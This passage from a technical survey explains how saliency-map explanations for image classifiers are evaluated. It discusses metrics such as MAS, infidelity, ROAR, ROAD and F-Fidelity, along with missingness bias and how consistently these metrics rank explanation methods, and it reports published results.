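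- The model response $MR_k$ is the target score, rescaled so that the curve rises from 0 to 1 without dipping.
- The density response $DR_k$ is the share of the map's total saliency that lies in the pixels restored so far.

The insertion version is

$$\text{MAS}_{\text{ins}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N} MR_k - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N} \left|MR_k - DR_k\right|$$

If the top 10% of pixels hold 30% of the saliency, they should produce 30% of the change in the output. For deletion, where a lower score is better, both curves fall and the metric adds the penalty instead of subtracting it.

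In the three-pixel example, the model response is 0, 0.75, 1 and 1. The exact map has the same density response, so it gets no penalty and scores 0.75 by the trapezoid rule. The flat map has only about a third of its saliency in the first pixel and scores 0.50. The peaked map has 99% there and scores 0.67.

Walker and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a warplane, for which a variant of Integrated Gradients had a better insertion area (0.992) than guided backpropagation (0.975), another gradient-based method. The Integrated Gradients map also had a lot of faint noise. Subtracting a noise penalty of 0.183 from its score and 0.067 from the other reversed the order, to 0.809 against 0.908. The researchers regard the reversal as correct because the guided backpropagation map is sharper, but that is a judgement by eye, which label-free metrics are partly meant to avoid.

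The MAS formula favours sharp maps. Wherever the density response is below the model response, $MR_k - |MR_k - DR_k|$ equals $DR_k$, so that part of the score comes from the map alone. When Walker and colleagues added a constant of 5% to 50% of the maximum to every pixel of a map, the original insertion and deletion scores did not change, while MAS changed by 20% to 28%. This confirms that MAS uses the map's values, which the definitions already guarantee.

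Walker and colleagues also tested whether each metric ranks three explanation methods in the same order from image to image, using Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement. With ResNet101 on ImageNet, α rose from 0.479 to 0.634 for insertion and from 0.378 to 0.678 for deletion. More consistent rankings are useful, but a metric that only measured graininess would probably rank the three methods consistently too, because Walker and colleagues chose them for how different their maps look.

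### Infidelity

A more direct test is to treat the map as a prediction. If we alter the image in some way, the map's values should tell us how much the output will change. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define infidelity as the average squared error of this prediction:

$$\text{INFD}(\Phi, f, x) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left(I^{T}\Phi(f,x) - \big(f(x) - f(x - I)\big)\right)^2\right]$$

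Here Φ is the saliency map and *I* is a random perturbation subtracted from the image. The first term is the predicted drop in the output, calculated by multiplying each pixel's saliency by the change to that pixel and adding up the results. The second term is the actual drop. A lower score is better. For maps whose values represent contributions to the output, the prediction is the sum of the values over the removed pixels.

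The size of the values now matters, so doubling a perfect map would ruin it. To compare methods fairly, Yeh and colleagues first rescale each map by the factor that suits it best. After this step, and with one pixel removed at a time, the three maps compare as follows:

| Map | Sparsity | Deletion Correlation | MAS insertion | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Flat | 2.00 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.061 |
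| Peaked | 2.97 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.013 |

MAS and infidelity both put the flat map last, while Deletion Correlation puts the peaked map last.

The choice of perturbation largely decides which method wins. Yeh and colleagues prove that if the perturbation is a tiny change to one pixel, the map with the lowest infidelity is the gradient. If it removes one pixel completely, the best map corresponds to single-pixel occlusion, and with Kernel SHAP's distribution of masks it corresponds to the Shapley values. For photographs they prefer to remove random squares, because neighbouring pixels can make up for scattered missing ones. These are their results with square removal, where "Square" is the map that minimises this version of infidelity:

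| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 2.38 | 15.99 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.88 | 16.03 | 0.24 |
| Kernel SHAP | 1.20 | 5.78 | not tested |
| Square | 0.46 | 2.27 | 0.04 |

Square scores best by construction, as Yeh and colleagues point out. It would help to add a row for a map of zeros, which predicts no change. Any map can be rescaled by zero, so with the best rescaling factor, no map can score worse than this one. Without that row, we can't tell whether 0.25 on ImageNet is mediocre or no better than predicting no change.

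### Sensitivity-n

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* proposes a related property called sensitivity-n. A map has it if, for every set *S* of *n* pixels, the saliency values add up to the drop in the output when those pixels are removed:

$$\sum_{i \in S} R_i = f_c(x) - f_c(x_{\setminus S})$$

When *n* is the total number of pixels, this property only requires the map's values to add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the intact and empty images, which Integrated Gradients guarantees. Single-pixel occlusion has the property for *n* = 1. But the paper proves that none of the five methods it studies can have it for every *n* unless the model behaves linearly.

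In the two-wheeled car example, removing either wheel alone doesn't change the score, so sensitivity-1 requires each wheel to have a value of 0. Removing both lowers the score by 0.8, so sensitivity-2 requires their values to add up to 0.8. No map can satisfy both conditions, because one number per region cannot describe an interaction between regions.

In practice, one measures how closely a map satisfies the property. The experiment used 100 random sets of pixels of each size, from one pixel to about 80% of the image, and correlated their summed saliency with the drop in the output. Single-pixel occlusion did best for very small sets and became steadily worse as they grew, while Integrated Gradients was better at capturing the joint effect of many pixels. On a shallow network that classified film reviews, all the methods did about equally well because the model was nearly linear. The test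 is weaker than the property it is based on, because all the sets in each correlation have the same size, so adding a constant to every value in the map raises every sum equally and leaves the correlation unchanged.

### Maps that were never meant as predictions

A map can do badly on these metrics because it answers a different question. The same paper gives the example of two investments, where the capital after ten years is

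$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

Suppose someone puts $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second. The gradient is 1.05 for the first and 10 for the second, which correctly shows where an extra dollar would earn more. But the first investment contributes $105,000 of the final capital and the second only $10,000, so reading the gradient as a list of contributions gets even their order wrong.

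*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) notes that gradients and contributions have different units. A gradient is measured in output per unit of input, while a contribution is measured in output. The infidelity metric accounts for this by multiplying each pixel's gradient by the change in that pixel. However, a gradient still describes only the effect of tiny changes, and blacking out a square is a large change.

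RISE has a different problem, because its values are average scores rather than changes in the score. If we read them as predictions, removing the sky from the car image should lower the output by 0.7, but it doesn't change the output. Subtracting the lowest value from every value in the map would fix this without changing the ranking.

A method that scores badly on infidelity or MAS may therefore still rank pixels well. The bad score does matter if people will read the colours as amounts, as they easily might with a heatmap. Before choosing a metric, an evaluator should decide whether the map needs to show amounts or only a ranking.

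### The share of pixels is not the share of information

Deletion and insertion curves plot the target score against the fraction of pixels changed. Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) object in *XRAI* that equal numbers of pixels can carry very different amounts of information. For example, a cat is much easier to recognise from a sketch than from a patch of its fur with the same number of pixels.

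Their performance information curves use compressed file size instead. The procedure starts from a blurred image and restores the most salient pixels first, as insertion does. At each stage, it saves the partly restored image as a WebP file and divides the file size by that of the original. This ratio goes on the horizontal axis. The vertical axis is either accuracy over many images (the accuracy information curve, AIC) or the class probability relative to the intact image (the softmax information curve, SIC). A larger area under the curve is better.

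For example, suppose two maps each restore 5% of the pixels and bring the probability to 0.6, but the first restores scattered edges and makes the file 20% of its original size, while the second restores one smooth patch and makes it 8%. Insertion treats them equally, but the information curves favour the second. These are some of the results on ResNet50:

| Method | SIC | AIC |
|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.749 | 0.728 |
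| Grad-CAM | 0.760 | 0.727 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 0.515 | 0.527 |
| Edge detector | 0.473 | 0.552 |
| Random | 0.445 | 0.473 |
| Gradient × input | 0.315 | 0.392 |

XRAI, the paper's own method, adds up Integrated Gradients over whole segments. Grad-CAM has a better SIC than XRAI, contrary to the text's claim that XRAI outperforms everything. The edge detector, which ignores the model, beats Integrated Gradients on AIC.

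File size is also an imperfect measure of information. Gravel or grass takes many bytes to store even if it is useless to the classifier, and scattered sharp pixels compress badly. Plotting against file size instead of area therefore tends to help methods that mark solid regions, such as XRAI. Kapishnikov and colleagues consider this a correction, because plotting against area puts such methods at a disadvantage. The curves still use only the order of the pixels, as Walker and colleagues point out, so all three maps from the beginning of this section would get equal scores here too.

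### What happens to rival classes

The target score can fall for different reasons. Suppose a model gives a photograph a probability of 0.70 for "blue grosbeak" and 0.20 for "grandala", another blue bird. With invented numbers, hiding the body or the wings might have these effects:

| Hidden region | Blue grosbeak | Grandala | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.20 | |
| Body | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
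| Wings | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Removing either the body or the wings lowers the target score by 0.40. Removing the body reduces the model's confidence in both species, but removing the wings makes it misclassify one as the other, because the wings distinguish them.

Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, measure this with the relative confidence drop in the last column. If $p^c$ and $p^d$ are the probabilities of the target class and its most similar rival, and stars mark the values after hiding the most salient pixels, then

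$$RD = (p^c - p^c_\star) - (p^d - p^d_\star)$$

With only two classes, the rival gains exactly what the target loses, so the relative drop is twice the ordinary drop and adds nothing.

Their method, Finer-CAM, makes a class-activation map explain the target's logit minus a fraction of a similar class's logit, instead of the target's logit alone. On a dataset of 525 bird species, this improved Grad-CAM's deletion score only from 0.079 to 0.076, but raised the relative drop from 0.174 to 0.192 when they hid the top 5% of pixels. On photographs of cars, the deletion score stayed at 0.024 and the relative drop rose from 0.055 to 0.060. The relative drop evidently measures something that deletion misses, but it also resembles Finer-CAM's own objective. Zhang, Gu and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the target with just the second most probable class directly optimises the relative drop. That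 version reached a relative drop of 0.198 with no improvement in deletion.

Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, extend the comparison to a whole curve. They start with a map of why the model might favour class B over class A and hide its top 10% of pixels, then 20%, and so on up to 90%. They then take the area under $f_A - f_B$, which is large if hiding those pixels shifts the model towards A.

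They also point out that the same map can help answer one question but not another. Fur texture may help explain why a model chose "husky" over "shih-tzu", but not why it chose "dog" over "cat". A low relative drop therefore counts against a map only if the question is what separates the target class from that particular alternative.

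## Does the score fall because evidence is gone or because the image looks strange?

The score usually falls for both reasons, and an ordinary deletion score can't separate them. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour. The accuracy of a normal ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch on photographs altered in the same way, it reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels held enough evidence to classify most of the photographs correctly, but the normal network could not use it.

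A photograph full of holes is an out-of-distribution input, unlike anything the network saw in training. How much this strangeness lowers the score depends on the shape and position of the holes, so it can change which saliency map ranks first. If the effect were the same for all holes, it would lower every map's deletion curve equally and leave the ranking unchanged.

### What a convolutional network does with holes

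Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call this effect missingness bias. They divided ImageNet photographs into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and blacked the patches out one after another. When they had removed a random half of the patches, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". A picture covered in black squares does somewhat resemble a crossword. With only a quarter of the image black, the new predictions were already largely unrelated in meaning to the original ones. Predictions also changed quickly when the least salient patches were removed first.

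If the score falls because the image looks strange, the metric can fail to separate good saliency maps from random ones. Jain and colleagues ran top-k ablation on ResNet-50 with four kinds of LIME map: the network's own, one from a second ResNet-50 trained with a different random seed, one from a vision transformer, and a random one. Hiding the top patches flipped the predictions at about the same rate for all four. Masks from Fong and Vedaldi's deletion game also did no better than random ones.

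The strange look of hidden regions may affect the maps as well as the test, because LIME also hides regions to produce its maps. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight different colours for the hidden regions, and the top patches for different colours agreed little more than random choices would.

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) report in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* that removing random patches lowered ResNet-50's accuracy faster than removing the most salient patches first, so the random ranking would have received a better deletion score. They explain that salient patches tend to be next to each other, so removing them leaves one large hole, while scattered black patches look like a maze. A map can therefore get a better deletion score because its top pixels are scattered.

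### Black, mean colour, noise and blur

The obvious remedy is a better replacement value, but each one leaves something behind:

| Replacement | What survives of the removed region | What the replacement adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Its outline | Dark shapes with hard edges |
| Mean colour | Its outline | Hard edges, usually with less contrast |
| A random colour for every pixel | Its outline | A grainy texture |
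| Blur | Its colours and coarse shapes | Soft patches |
| Average of neighbouring pixels | Whatever the surroundings imply | Smooth patches |
| Generated content | Whatever the generator can guess | Invented detail |

Jain and colleagues found much the same bias whether they filled the removed patches with black, the mean colour, one random colour per image or a random colour for every pixel. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that grey worked better than black but still poorly. Jain and colleagues also tried patches of up to 56 × 56 pixels, and the bias weakened for the largest but did not disappear. Superpixels had the same problem.

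Blur reduced the bias more than the plain colours did. However, Jain and colleagues could still roughly recognise the class in fully blurred photographs, which supports Petsiuk and colleagues' decision not to use blur for deletion.

### ROAR: remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues took a different approach, which was to make the strange images familiar. Their method, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), works as follows:

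1. Compute a saliency map for every image in the training set and the test set.
2. Replace the top 10% of pixels in every image with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training set and measure its accuracy on the altered test set.
4. Repeat with the top 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.

If the maps are good, accuracy should fall a long way. ROAR scores an explanation method over a whole dataset, so it cannot score the map of a single image.

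The experiments used ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Food-101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of birds). These are the accuracies after removal of the top 90%, averaged over five trainings, where lower is better:

| Ranking | ImageNet | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact images | 76.68 | 84.54 | 66.65 |
| Random | 63.53 | 68.37 | 38.12 |
| Edge detector | 65.94 | 69.58 | 44.33 |
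| Gradient | 66.75 | 78.36 | 56.08 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 80.87 | 60.30 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 | 75.69 | 59.76 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 8.34 | 12.40 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 15.69 | 9.23 |

The three basic methods did worse than random on all three datasets. According to the text, this was true at every level of removal, but guided backpropagation was slightly better than random at 10%. Without retraining, all three had seemed to work. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of SmoothGrad's noisy gradient maps, and VarGrad takes their variance. Both did far better than random. Ordinary SmoothGrad generally did no better than a single gradient map.

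ROAR takes a lot of compute. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs. Half of the datasets were for a variant that keeps the top pixels instead of removing them, and this variant separated the methods poorly. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) needed 120 training runs to compare eight methods on one dataset, and left out ImageNet because of the compute required.

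### The retrained network is a different network

The stronger objection to ROAR is that it tests a retrained network instead of the one being explained. The earlier classifier recognises cars by the road, so a correct map marks the road. ROAR removes the road from every photograph and trains a new network, which learns to recognise the cars themselves. Accuracy barely falls, so the correct map gets a bad score. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of whether an explanation method finds the key features of the dataset.

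Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluated model is not the original one. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If it does not fall, the pixels may have been uninformative, or other pixels may carry the same information, so a bad ROAR result is weaker evidence than a good one.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* defends retraining with an artificial dataset of 16 features, only four of which carry information about the class. The worst possible ranking puts the other twelve first. Removing those twelve without retraining made accuracy fall quickly. With retraining, accuracy held until removal reached the four informative features. The paper concludes that a test without retraining can make a completely wrong ranking look good.

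The formula behind the data allows another reading. Each example is

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}$$

where *z* determines the class and the vector *a* is nonzero only for the four informative features. The noise η enters all 16 features and is about ten times as strong as the signal. A linear model can use the twelve "uninformative" features to cancel this noise, so it will generally give them weight, and removing them hurts because the model really does use them. The ranking is wrong about where the class information is, but the fall in accuracy is a genuine fact about that model. Retraining hides it, because the new model learns to cancel the noise using only the features that are left.

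### The shape of the holes can reveal the class

Retraining also creates a new problem. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or right of an image, and a good map marks the object. Removing the marked pixels leaves a hole on that side of the image. A retrained network can use the hole's position to answer correctly, so accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score.

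Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give this example and describe the general case with mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If *C* is the class, *M* is the mask of removed pixels and *x′* is the altered image, then

$$I(x'; C) = I(x'; C \mid M) + I(M; C) - I(M; C \mid x')$$

The left side is the class information that a retrained network can use. The first term on the right is the information in the surviving pixels, which the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask itself. The third offsets the second to the extent that the altered image conceals the mask. If the removed pixels all have one constant colour, the mask is visible in the image, so the third term is zero and nothing offsets the mask's information.

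To measure this leak, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on only the black-and-white masks for CIFAR-10 images. With masks from Integrated Gradients averaged over noisy copies of each image, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for one trained on the full images. The shape of the masked regions therefore contained almost all the information needed for the task.

This probably explains part of ROAR's most striking result. The mask from a real map may reveal a lot about the class, whereas a random mask reveals nothing, so real maps start at a disadvantage. It doesn't explain the whole result, because SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad easily beat random masks despite this disadvantage.

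### ROAD: hide the holes and skip the retraining

Rong and colleagues' answer is to make the holes hard to see. Their method, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), fills them by noisy linear imputation:

1. For each removed pixel, write an equation that sets it equal to a weighted mean of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours have weight 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each.
2. Put in the values of the neighbours that are still there. Removed neighbours stay in the equation as unknowns.
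3. Solve all the equations together.
4. Add a little random noise, so that a network can't recognise a filled pixel by its being an exact average.

For example, if the direct neighbours are 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3 and the diagonal ones are 0.6, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, the missing pixel gets 2.1/6 + 1.8/12 = 0.50. In a larger hole, the equations are linked, and the values spread inwards from the edge. Rong and colleagues also trained a small network to spot replaced pixels. The network made almost no mistakes when the replaced pixels all had one colour, but many more when they were filled in with this method.

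They then ranked eight gradient-based methods by accuracy after removal, and compared the rankings from different versions of the test. The figures are rank correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement:

| Comparison | CIFAR-10, mean colour | CIFAR-10, linear | Food-101, mean colour | Food-101, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIF against LIF, both with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| MIF against LIF, both without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.03 |
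| With against without retraining, MIF | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| With against without retraining, LIF | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The last two rows are the best evidence for ROAD. With linear imputation, retraining hardly changes the ranking on either dataset, so an evaluator can skip it. Evaluating one method on CIFAR-10 took 33 seconds with ROAD, about 99% less than the 3,903 seconds ROAR took. The time saved comes entirely from skipping retraining, since filling holes with the mean colour and not retraining took only 18 seconds.

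The evidence that ROAD makes the two removal orders agree is weaker. ROAD improves agreement considerably on CIFAR-10, but on Food-101 the version Rong and colleagues recommend (linear imputation, no retraining) produces less agreement than filling with the mean colour (−0.03 against 0.32). They call this a slight decrease and say the methods' curves were so close together that small differences changed their order. If so, ROAD did not reliably separate the methods on these larger photographs.

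Agreement between the MIF and LIF orders does not prove that a test is good. The example of the car's two wheels showed that the two orders can correctly disagree when evidence is redundant, and Rong and colleagues accept that perfect agreement may not be desirable.

### Estimating the artefact from the two orders

The two removal orders also offer a rough way to estimate how much damage the holes do by themselves. If the lowest-ranked pixels hold no evidence, any fall in accuracy from removing them must be an artefact. Subtracting that fall from the one for the highest-ranked pixels should leave the effect of the lost evidence. Rong and colleagues report the accuracies needed to try this. These are for Integrated Gradients averaged over noisy copies, on CIFAR-10 without retraining, where accuracy on intact images was 84.5%:

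| Replacement | Top 10% removed | Bottom 10% removed | Top 50% removed | Bottom 50% removed | Top 90% removed | Bottom 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 44.1 | 74.3 | 14.7 | 57.6 | 10.9 | 46.7 |
| Linear | 67.7 | 82.2 | 45.6 | 81.0 | 24.6 | 56.7 |
| Generated | 74.5 | 80.8 | 66.6 | 77.5 | 25.5 | 33.0 |

With mean-colour filling, removing the bottom 10% lowers the score by about 10 points and removing the top 10% lowers it by about 40. We therefore estimate that 10 points of the 40-point drop come from the artefact and 30 from lost evidence. With linear imputation, the same calculation gives about 2 points from the artefact and 14 or 15 from lost evidence.

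The pixels and the network are the same in both cases, so the lost evidence should be the same too. The difference probably arises partly because holes do more damage on the object than in the background, so subtraction removes too little of the artefact. Linear imputation probably also contributes by restoring some of the evidence from neighbouring pixels. The subtraction is a useful check, but it doesn't measure either quantity precisely.

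### Filling the hole with generated content

A generative model can fill a removed region with pixels that look like part of a photograph. Rong and colleagues tested GAIN, a network trained to fill in missing data. Of the three replacements, GAIN produced the most natural-looking images, and the pixels it filled in were the hardest for their detector to identify.

Generated content still did not make the best test. The MIF and LIF rankings had a correlation of −0.07 on CIFAR-10 without retraining, compared with 0.58 for linear imputation. A possible reason is that the generator puts back some of the evidence that the test was meant to remove. In the accuracies above, replacing the most important half of the pixels rather than the least important half makes a difference of 35 points with linear imputation but only 11 with generated content. When 90% of the pixels are gone, the generator has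 too little to work from, and accuracy is lower than with either of the simpler replacements, even when the most important pixels remain.

Balasubramanian and Feizi make the same objection with the example of a dog whose snout has been masked. The generator may draw another snout, because that is the most likely thing to find there. The target score then stays high, however much the classifier relied on the snout. A generator can also add new patterns, as GAIN did on a dog's body in one of Rong and colleagues' examples, and a classifier might react to those.

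Generated content therefore changes what the test measures. Filling a region with a constant colour measures how the output changes when the region disappears. Filling it with a good generator measures how the output changes when the region is replaced by a typical continuation of its surroundings, which is closer to what Zintgraf and colleagues measured when they sampled replacements from a model of the nearby pixels. A region can matter a great deal by the first measure and very little by the second. Researchers who use generated content should say so and show some of the filled images, so that readers can check whether the evidence is gone.

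### Leaving the region out altogether

Some networks don't need replacement pixels for the hidden parts of an image. A vision transformer turns each patch of the image into a token, a list of numbers that includes the patch's position, and processes the tokens as a set. Jain and colleagues dropped the tokens of the hidden patches and left the other tokens' positions unchanged, so the network received nothing in place of the hidden patches.

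The transformer, ViT-S, usually kept its prediction even with large parts of the image missing. When its prediction changed, the new class was related to the original one. The top-k ablation test also began to work. ViT-S's own LIME map flipped the most predictions, a map from a ViT-S with a different seed came second, and the random map and ResNet-50's map flipped few. Training the transformer with half the patches missing barely changed its behaviour, so the test could use the original network.

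Part of this advantage comes from the architecture, since blacking out patches also did less harm to ViT-S than to ResNet-50. Dropping tokens helped further. However, the method is coarse, because it must drop a whole patch even if the superpixel covers only a corner of it. It also doesn't work for convolutional networks.

Balasubramanian and Feizi developed layer masking for that case. It carries a mask through the network along with the image, and at each convolutional layer it does the following:

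1. Set the hidden area to zero.
2. Fill a narrow border inside the hidden area with the average of the visible values next to it. The border is as wide as the layer's filter, so the filter does not meet a sudden edge.
3. Apply the layer as usual.
4. Update the mask, counting a position in the output as visible if any part of its input was visible.

At the end, the network averages its features over the visible area only. Without retraining, ResNet-50 stayed above 70% accuracy on ImageNet with up to half of the 16 × 16 patches removed at random.

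Transformers were still more robust than ResNet-50 with layer masking. High accuracy with random holes shows that the holes do little damage, but a good test also needs the score to fall when important evidence disappears. Balasubramanian and Feizi address this partly through LIME, whose maps matched the images' salient features better with layer masking than with black or grey fill.

### Fine-tuning on random holes

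In ROAR, the saliency maps determine which pixels are missing during training, so the shape of the holes can leak the class. Random holes avoid this because their shape is unrelated to the class. When Jain and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with a random half of each image's patches blacked out, its own LIME map finally did better than the other three maps in the ablation test. One such network can also be used to test every explanation method, whereas ROAR needs new networks for each.

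Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, build a metric on this idea. They fine-tune the existing classifier on images with up to a fraction β of the pixels randomly missing. During the test, they never remove more than that fraction, so the network only sees holes of a size it has practised on. And instead of removing all of the top *s* pixels, they remove a random sample of them. The share they remove is

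$$\alpha^{+} = \min\left(\alpha,\ \frac{\beta n}{s}\right)$$

where *n* is the number of pixels in the image and α is the share they would take without the limit. Take an image of 1,000 pixels with α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, so the limit is 100 pixels. From the top 100 pixels, the test removes a random 50. From the top 500, it would remove 250, but the limit reduces this to 100. The score is the resulting drop in accuracy. A companion score removes pixels from outside the top *s* in the same way, and there a small drop is good.

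To test the metric, Zheng and colleagues needed maps whose correct order they knew. They took a map from an established method and added increasing amounts of random noise, which gave six versions from intact to fully random. A good metric should rank the noisier versions lower. The figures below are for removal of important pixels, and −1 means that the metric recovered the correct order perfectly:

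| Dataset and original map | Ordinary removal | ROAR | Random sample, no fine-tuning | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

F-Fidelity is best or tied for best in every row. But in three of the four rows, removing a random sample does equally well without fine-tuning, so most of the gain comes from removing fewer pixels. Fine-tuning makes a clear difference only for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, where the result is still far from perfect. When the test removed unimportant pixels instead, all four metrics recovered the correct order on both datasets.

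In the second row, ordinary removal and ROAR rank the maps in nearly the reverse of the correct order. For ordinary removal, the likely reason is the same as for Balasubramanian and Feizi's odd result. An intact Grad-CAM map marks one compact region, while a noisy version scatters its top pixels over the image. Removing scattered pixels disrupts a convolutional network more, so the noisy map looks better.

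Zheng and colleagues' test shows only that F-Fidelity can rank better and worse versions of one map, which is easier than ranking maps from different methods. The test also assumes that the original map was reasonably faithful, since adding noise to a bad map may not make it worse.

*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) proposes another metric of this type, the in-domain single-deletion score. It deletes one region at a time, using networks fine-tuned so that images with a deleted region are in domain. It is meant to avoid both out-of-distribution inputs and ROAR's leak, and to allow comparisons between models as well as between maps. The paper ranks 23 explanation methods with it. Integrated Gradients, which did worse than random under ROAR, could surpass class-activation and perturbation-based methods. Models built to be explainable scored much better than standard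 ones, but the paper also found a trade-off between a model's score and its accuracy.

The two benchmarks also lead to different conclusions about negative values. Hooker and colleagues found that squaring a map, which ranks pixels by absolute value, improved every basic method, and they suggested that size may matter more than sign. The 2024 paper concludes that sign matters more than researchers had assumed. This may be because ROAR measures how much class information a pixel carries, including evidence against the class. A test that follows one class score can show whether a region raised or lowered it.

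### Does the tuned model still stand for the original?

Fine-tuning changes the network much less than training from scratch, but it still produces a different network. This difference could affect the answer, because a network that is often shown images with missing parts may learn to rely less on any single part.

The earlier classifier needs both wheels to recognise a car, but training on random holes may teach it to accept one. Hiding a wheel would then lower the original network's score by 0.8 but not change the tuned network's score. A map that correctly marked each wheel as necessary to the original network would get no credit for it when tested on the tuned one. This example is hypothetical, but Jain and colleagues found a large gap between the standard and retrained versions of ResNet-50 when they removed patches. Some of that gap comes from reducing the artefact, as intended. The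 rest could come from a change in what the network relies on, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes.

An evaluator can check how often the two networks make the same prediction on intact images, and whether the same explanation method gives similar maps for both. Agreement would make the tuned network a more credible substitute, but it would not prove that both networks use the same evidence, particularly since the evaluator is still testing the maps.

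The problem disappears if people use the tuned network itself, because the explanation and the test then concern the same model. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) takes this approach with RoBERTa, a language model, fine-tuning it on texts with some of the words masked so that masking words to test an explanation no longer produces an unfamiliar input. A statistical test confirmed that the masked texts were in distribution, and performance did not fall on any of 16 datasets. But the fine-tuning has to happen before deployment, so it can't help someone explain a decision that an ordinary classifier has already made.

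## Do different metrics rank explanation methods the same way?

Metrics often rank explanation methods differently, sometimes in nearly the opposite order. In *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024) scored eight methods on ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50. Integrated Gradients came first by deletion and seventh by insertion, while RISE came first by insertion and sixth by deletion.

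Some disagreement between metrics is legitimate, because a region can be necessary for a prediction without being sufficient for it. But rankings also change with implementation details that aren't meant to affect the comparison, such as the colour used to replace removed pixels.

### Three kinds of reliability

Without correct saliency maps to compare against, nobody can directly test whether a metric measures faithfulness. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) therefore tested whether metrics give consistent results, which any valid metric must do. They borrowed their checks from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement. They treated the saliency methods as a battery of tests and each image as a rater who administers them.

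The experiment used one small convolutional network and all 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. The methods were gradient size, gradient × input, deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP) and DeepSHAP (a fast approximation of Shapley values), with an edge detector as a control. The metrics were the AOPC, with up to 100 pixels removed starting with either the most or the least salient, and the correlation between each pixel's saliency and the effect of changing that pixel alone.

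| Kind of reliability | Question | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Inter-rater | Does a metric rank the methods in the same order on every image? | Krippendorff's α from 0.04 to 0.48 |
| Inter-method | Do the scores of different methods rise and fall together from image to image? | Mean rank correlations from 0.13 to 0.67 |
| Internal consistency | Do different metrics agree about the maps of one method? | Rank correlations from −0.22 to 0.77 |

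(Vandersmissen and Oramas use "inter-method reliability" for agreement between metrics, so it is worth checking what a paper means by the term.)

Every α value was below 0.65, which researchers often treat as the minimum for reliability. The highest was 0.48, but that calculation included the edge detector, which MIF removal consistently ranked low. Without the edge detector, the highest was 0.37. The α for MIF removal fell to 0.13 when random colours were used instead of the mean colour.

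A low α does not mean that the average ranking is wrong. With only two methods and many images, if one method beats the other on a share *p* of the images, the formula for α reduces to

$$\alpha = (2p - 1)^2$$

If a method wins on 80% of images, α is 0.36, and it must win on about 90% for α to reach 0.65. A method that wins on 60% of 10,000 images is almost certainly better on average by that metric, although α is only 0.04. Low values should therefore mainly concern people who want to judge a single map or predict which method will score best on the next image.

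Inter-method reliability is harder to interpret. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) justifies it by arguing that an image that scores high with one saliency method should score high with the others, because the model stays the same. But a metric that ignored the saliency maps and measured only how easily each prediction collapses would pass this test perfectly.

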